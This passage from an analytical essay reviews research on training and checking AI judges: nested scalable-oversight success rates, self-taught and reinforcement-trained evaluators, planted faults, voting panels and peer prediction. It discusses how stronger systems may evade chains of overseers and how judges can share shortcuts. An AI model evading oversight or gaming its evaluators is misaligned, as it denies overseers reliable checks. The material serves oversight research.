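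More steps make the gap at each step smaller, but they also create more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues express ability in Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Let g be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, n the number of equal steps, and a the overseer's advantage when both sides have the same general ability. If both sides benefit equally from being more capable, their model gives

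$$P(\text{success}) = \left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(g/n-a)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

The table applies this formula to a gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% | 30.6% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% | 88.2% |

Engels and colleagues prove that when overseeing is exactly as easy as evading oversight, a single step is best and every further step makes things worse. Their calculations suggest the same when evading is easier. When overseeing is easier, a few steps can help, but too many are still harmful. Even if the overseer's advantage is overwhelming, the best number levels off at about one step for every 174 points of the gap, or two steps in this example.

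They also estimated success from games between language models in which one side had to oversee the other. With a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success ranged from 9.4 to 51.7 percent. The highest figure came from debate, where a judge who guesses wins half the time. In games where greater ability helped overseers more than it helped the systems they oversaw, the best number of steps grew with the gap.

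These percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the chains from them, assuming the steps were independent, but one undetected failure might make the next more likely. They also prompted their models to act as adversaries and took general ability from an imperfect public ranking. The product rule suits a developer who must be sure that no level has failed, but it is too strict for training a judge, where a meta-judge's scattered mistakes can cancel out over thousands of labels, as weak-to-strong generalization also illustrates.

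### When another level pays

When a meta-judge trains a judge, adding another level is worth trying if the meta-judge's written reasons contain something specific to check and the new evaluator can check it more accurately than the meta-judge. For example, a meta-judge might reject a judgment because it thinks the judgment misquotes the answer. A meta-meta-judge, or a program that searches the text, can quickly check the quotation. That is a much easier task than the meta-judge's, and the chain can end there.

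Adding another model above a fixed meta-judge adds little when that model would see the same material, share the same blind spots and have to solve the same problem again. It is also unnecessary when the meta-judge is already accurate enough for the improvement the developers want. In these cases, the extra computation is better used for more judgments, or for a procedure like debate that gives the existing meta-judge better evidence.

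Developers can test which case they are in before adding another level. People would mark the better judgment in several hundred pairs, including many that the meta-judge gets wrong. Developers could then compare a meta-meta-judge with a majority vote over repeated runs of the existing meta-judge, using the same amount of computation for each. If the new level doesn't beat the vote, or helps only on pairs where the meta-judge was already inconsistent, it adds little that repetition wouldn't. The most important pairs are those the meta-judge gets wrong every time, because a vote can't correct them.

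## Known answers, better evidence and agreement in place of a further judge

The regress objection depends on the premise that a judge improves only through feedback from an evaluator above it. Improvement could also come from known answers, better evidence or agreement among judgments. Training on known answers works well enough to refute the premise, although its clearest successes are on tasks where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

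### Making one answer worse on purpose

Few prompts come with an answer key for judges. Developers can create one by producing two answers and making one worse than the other, so they know the right verdict in advance.

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) did this without human preference labels. For each user prompt, a model writes an ordinary answer, then a slightly different prompt and a good answer to that one. For the question about bread going stale in the fridge, the altered prompt might be "Why does bread go mouldy faster in a warm kitchen?" A careful answer about mould is a bad answer to the question about staleness, so the procedure labels it the worse of the two answers.

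The judge then assesses each pair up to 15 times. The procedure randomly picks one judgment with the right verdict to keep, and discards the pair if no judgment has it. Fine-tuning on the kept judgments produces the next judge, which assesses the pairs again. Each round of training starts from the original model, so it benefits from earlier rounds only through the judgments it trains on.

Wang and colleagues started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and about 20,600 reasoning prompts from real users. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers, rose from 75.4 to 83.9 percent in the first round and reached 88.3 percent in the fifth. The same training on human-labelled pairs reached 87.0 percent. These scores are old, but they show that a judge can improve over several rounds without a further judge to evaluate it.

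When the right answer is known, a judge can learn from correct verdicts that it rarely reaches. If it gets a pair wrong nine times in ten, 15 attempts will still include at least one correct verdict to learn from 79 percent of the time. But checking verdicts against the known answer also lets through lucky guesses. A judge that tossed a coin would almost always produce a correct verdict within 15 attempts, whatever reasons it gave.

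What the judge learns also depends on what is wrong with the bad answers. Although all the prompts involved reasoning, the RewardBench score for reasoning rose only from 78.5 to 81.0 percent, while the score for difficult chat questions rose from 58.9 to 84.2 percent. This may be because the bad answers were good answers to the wrong question, so they failed on relevance rather than reasoning. One round of training on school mathematics, where the worse answer had a wrong result, raised the reasoning score to 83.0 percent but did not improve the score for difficult chat questions.

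A judge that practised on answers about mould might therefore learn to reject irrelevant answers and still accept the claim that dry air makes bread stale. Developers could teach it to reject false causes by inserting one into an otherwise good answer, but they would have to know that the cause is false. The method also assumes that the altered answer is worse. Wang and colleagues add that the starting model must already judge reasonably well.

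### Rewarding the right verdict

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to the same idea. It trains a judge on 17,000 pairs made with altered prompts and 5,000 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, where the worse answer fails to reach the known result. The judge writes its reasoning and picks an answer. It receives a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and no other model grades its reasoning.

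The table shows percentages for two Llama models before and after this training. PPE Correctness uses answers that a program or answer key can check, and PPE Preference uses votes by people. JudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if the judge is right with the two answers shown in either order.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
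| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |

The RewardBench figures are somewhat inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that test to choose which version of each model to report. The PPE figures are more informative: the larger judge gained 7 points on answers with a checkable result but only 0.4 points on human preferences. Within PPE Correctness, it gained most in mathematics, which was part of its training, rising from 73.1 to 86.0 percent.

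*Self-Taught Evaluators* shows a similar gap. Its judge's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 percent, though the judge gained more than 5 points on another set of human ratings. People also disagree with each other, so the highest score a judge can reach on preference tests may be well below 100 percent. Even so, these results give little reason to expect that practice on checkable answers will fully teach a judge what people find helpful.

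Known verdicts can also reduce position bias. When the 8B judge earned its point only for being right with the answers in both orders, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8 to 28.7 percent on PPE Correctness. Another version scored each answer separately, so its verdicts can't depend on the order, and earned a point if the better answer got the higher score. It gave equal scores in only 9.4 percent of cases.

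### A small reference set that steers the training

A judge stops learning from known answers once it has mastered them. In the kind of reinforcement learning used for J1, a judge learns nothing from a case if its attempts are all right or all wrong. The problem is worse if the judge will face harder cases than those it practised on.

*JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters that compares computer programs two at a time. The program that wins the most comparisons becomes the final choice. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, provide the correct verdicts during training, but the judge's input never includes their results.

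Most of the training data came from older, easier problems and weaker programming models. Qin and colleagues also had a small reference set of newer problems with programs from stronger models. Instead of training on this set, they used it to weight the older data. After each training step, they calculated how a little more weight on each example, or group of examples, would have changed the judge's loss on the reference set. The weight rises in proportion to

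learning signal × alignment.

The learning signal measures how much the judge can still learn from the example. For reinforcement learning it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of getting the example right. It falls from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p is 0.99. Alignment is positive if learning from the example also helps on the reference set, and negative if it hurts.

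The table shows how often the chosen program passed every test, averaged over ten evaluations of each judge.

| Training data | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Older data only | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Reference set only | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Both sets pooled | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| Older data, weighted with the reference set | 84.7% | 71.6% |

Picking programs at random would give 76.0 percent overall, and always finding a working program when one existed would give 87.0, so the weighting closes a noticeable part of the remaining gap. But the test set contained only 131 problems, and the reported percentages imply that 61 were hard. The gain over the older data alone is therefore less than two hard problems. Qin and colleagues call this gain statistically significant, but their significance test covers only variation between evaluations of the same trained judges. It doesn't show that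 the gain would survive retraining or a new set of problems.

The reference set does part of a meta-judge's job, since it determines which lessons the judge learns, but it is a fixed set of answers and doesn't grade judgments. It will eventually go out of date, as the older problems did. Developers will then need harder problems with reliable tests, which takes real work but doesn't require a better evaluator. The method works only where a program can check the outcome, and it misses any fault that the tests miss.

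### Planted faults and the cost of human labels

Known answers can also keep an evaluator honest. In "But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?" (2012), the economist David Rahman considers an employer who can't observe whether a monitor is doing its job. The employer occasionally asks workers in secret to slack off and pays the monitor for catching them. This gives the monitor a reason to look, so the employer doesn't need a second monitor.

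Developers could similarly plant the dry-air explanation in a hundred good answers and count how often a judge flags it. This works only if planted faults resemble natural ones and the judge can't tell them apart. To learn how often a judge misses natural faults, developers usually need people to label a sample.

Cheap verdicts from a model can replace some of these labels, but at most half of them if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved this limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, and a simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a judge also makes 100 mistakes when it grades them. At best, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and another 100 that are right, so only half its flags are correct. With unlimited cheap verdicts, the share of human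 labels still needed is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the model and the judge both have an error rate e, the best case is

$$\rho^2=\frac{1-2e}{2(1-e)},$$

which is always below one half. With e = 0.1 it is 0.44, so the developers need about 560 human labels to get the precision of 1,000. A judge that made only 20 mistakes could, at best, reduce the number to about 185.

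If a meta-meta-judge is no more accurate than the meta-judge, its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed for each test of the meta-judge's accuracy. This limit doesn't apply to training, but it matters for anyone who wants to retest a meta-judge after each round.

### Evidence the judge never saw

Sometimes a judge fails because its input lacks the necessary information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave judges the same instructions and varied only the material they saw. In one case, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its three retrieved passages didn't settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

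Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge catches and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 50 percent. The three judges scored between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the document and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it. Using Opus, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, made far less difference than supplying the document.

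Three judges don't establish a general limit, and a capable model may know many facts without a document, probably including why bread goes stale. But no model can work out from an answer alone what an unseen passage contained. Nor can a meta-judge that reads only the prompt, the answer and the judgment, or any further judge given the same input.

The type of evidence matters too. The table shows how well Gemini Flash identified errors in news summaries and in answers to questions with a single correct answer. For the summaries, the source is the article and the reference is a human-written summary; for the questions, the source is a supporting text and the reference is the correct answer.

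| Material shown with the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Source and reference | 61.8% | about 90% |

A correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treats points in a good summary as errors when the reference leaves them out. This mistake is less likely when a question has one right answer. In the bread example, a reference answer would probably help a judge check the cause, but the judge might also mark down a good explanation for adding something about storage.

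Giving a judge more material doesn't always help. When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text, it still found 98 percent of the errors it had found with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. Giving it an unrelated source raised the number of false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues let models revise their answers using a judge's feedback, and a program checked whether the results met requirements such as length and format. The answers met 84 percent of the requirements at first. After feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met only 70 percent, because the revisions fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements the answers had met. Feedback from a judge that had seen the instructions raised the original 84 percent to 88, but simply asking the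 models to revise raised it to 87. Giving them a program's exact list of failures raised it to 90.

Even a judge with the right material may not use it well. On arithmetic problems, feedback from Gemini Flash made solutions slightly worse even though the model had seen the problems, while feedback from Haiku improved them by nearly 6 points. The experiment used feedback to revise answers, not to train models, but labels from a badly informed judge would pose a similar danger in training.

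The study comes from a company, Hosho, and outsiders can't yet verify that its predictions preceded the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions tested met the thresholds set for them. The effect of the source appeared with all three judges and on all eleven parts of the claims test, so it is easier to trust than the theory behind those predictions.

Showing a judge the source document improves its verdicts but leaves its weights unchanged. Developers could use the better verdicts to train a judge that works without the source, but that judge would still lack information found only in a document it hasn't seen.

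### Eleven judges and a majority vote

When no known answer or better source is available, developers can ask several judges and follow the majority. If eleven judges are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 judges, it is right 98 percent of the time.

Real judges share errors, and how they share them affects whether voting helps. Suppose each judge is right 60 percent of the time, and in 37.5 percent of cases all the judges repeat one judge's verdict, while in the rest they decide independently. Voting still helps, though less than if they always decided independently. Now suppose half the cases are easy, with each judge right 90 percent of the time, and half are deceptive, with each judge right 30 percent of the time, and the judges decide independently within each half. Average accuracy is still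 60 percent and the correlation between two judges' errors is still 0.375, but voting now makes the result worse.

| How errors arise | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Judges sometimes repeat one verdict | 60% | 70% | 84% |
| Half the cases deceive most judges | 60% | 54% | 50% |

So developers can't tell from a measured correlation alone whether a panel will help. They also need to know whether most of the judges are wrong on certain kinds of cases, which could include fluent explanations that give a false cause.

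Repeated judgments by one model are often far from independent. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared single verdicts by GPT-4.1 with majority votes over five of its verdicts, on two tests of judging answers to questions about images. Accuracy went from 62.9 to 62.7 percent on one test and from 80.8 to 82.8 percent on the other. If the errors had been independent and the cases equally difficult, five votes would have reached about 73 and 95 percent. Voting over 32 judgments instead of using one raised the 70B J1 judge's overall PPE score only from 69.6 to 70.4.

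Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. These results don't apply directly to judges choosing between two answers, where there is only one wrong choice, but they are still a reason to test whether a panel's judges make independent errors before relying on it.

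Discussion among judges can make their biases worse. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined how groups of judges respond to an answer's position, its length, displayed reasoning and the apparent majority opinion. When the judges debated, their biases rose sharply after the first exchange and stayed high. A meta-judge that read separate judgments resisted this increase better, but according to Silva and colleagues, its bias was generally comparable to that of a single judge.

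### Learning from disagreement

Disagreement can be more useful than agreement because it shows where a judge is unreliable. Jwa and colleagues used disagreement to improve a judge without changing its weights or giving it correct answers, in a method they call Learning While Evaluating. The judge keeps a set of general instructions and uses them to write specific instructions for each new case. After giving a verdict, it reviews its decision and uses the review to revise the general instructions.

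In the selective version, the judge first compares the two answers in both orders. It uses and updates its evolving instructions only when the two verdicts conflict. This costs 3.9 times as much as a single verdict, which is less than the five-vote majority costs. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. A verdict is "consistent" if it is the same in both orders. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

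| Test and method | Consistent | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, ordinary judging | 80.1% | 52.9% | 27.2% |
| VL-RewardBench, selective method | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, ordinary judging | 86.3% | 74.7% | 11.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, selective method | 94.7% | 80.8% | 13.9% |

The judge became more accurate without a meta-judge or ground truth, which counts against the premise that a judge needs a higher judge to improve. Most of the conflicting verdicts became right, but some became consistently wrong. Jwa and colleagues also acknowledge that, without correct answers, the method cannot detect cases that the judge got wrong in both orders from the start.

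The gain isn't guaranteed for other models or when the instructions are constantly updated. When GPT-4.1 updated its instructions on all cases, the share of cases it judged correctly in both orders fell to 72.7 percent on Multimodal RewardBench. An open model with 235 billion parameters often failed to produce usable instructions.

### Peer prediction and internal coherence

Rewarding judges for simple agreement would be a mistake, because they could all call every answer good. Peer prediction is meant to reward agreement that carries information. One basic version compares how often two judges' verdicts agree on the same answer with how often they agree on different answers.

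Suppose half the answers are good, and two judges assess them independently with 80 percent accuracy. Their verdicts match 68 percent of the time on the same answer and 50 percent of the time on different answers, so their reward is the difference, 0.18. If both judges call everything good, their verdicts always match in both cases and the reward is zero. But if half the answers are long and both judges approve exactly those, their verdicts always match on the same answer and match half the time on different answers. The reward is then 0.50, far more than the 0.18 for assessing quality.

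The method therefore assumes that the judges' verdicts are correlated mainly because of the quality of the answers, not because the judges share a shortcut. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a more sophisticated version to language models. The paper reports that it restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even though the model computing the reward had only 0.135 billion parameters. But recovering truthfulness that a model once had may be easier than teaching a judge to recognise a mistake it has always made.

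*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses coherence within one model. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. For example, answer A can't be better than answer B while B is better than A. It then trains the model on those labels. The paper reports that on questions about mathematics and common misconceptions, the method worked about as well as training on correct labels. The method could not recover an arbitrary preference that the model had no basis for predicting.

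So coherence may bring out a distinction that the model already understands, but it doesn't protect against consistent mistakes. A model could believe that fridges dry bread out and label every explanation accordingly without contradicting itself. Coherence also gives people only circular grounds for trusting the labels.

Kumar and colleagues saw a related failure when they took a judge that lacked the source and added a check for contradictions within each answer. The share of errors the judge found fell from 65 to 30 percent, and false alarms fell too. The errors contradicted the source, but the answers were internally consistent.

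### Where there is no answer key

Many tasks have a known answer for only part of what makes a response good.

| Task | What can supply a known verdict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a numerical result | An answer key | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Computer programs | Tests | Untested faults and readability |
| Summaries of a document | The document | Which points deserve space |
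| Factual explanations | A reliable reference, or a planted error | Clarity and the right amount of detail |
| Forecasts and new scientific claims | Later events or experiments | Nearly everything until then |
| Advice, humour and conflicts between values | Usually nothing beyond human opinion | Which opinions should count |

For the bread question, developers can use known answers to train a judge to assess the cause, and they can collect human preferences about clarity. They would need to test the two skills separately, because a judge can get better at spotting false causes without learning which explanations readers find useful.

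Advice and humour are harder because there may be no correct verdict. Developers can test a judge by planting an obvious flaw, such as advice that ignores the user's question, but this is a poor test of how well it chooses between two thoughtful replies. For that, the judge needs information about what people want. It may have learned this from human writing, and agreement methods can then elicit it. If it hasn't, the information has to come from people, and another model can help only if it already has that information.
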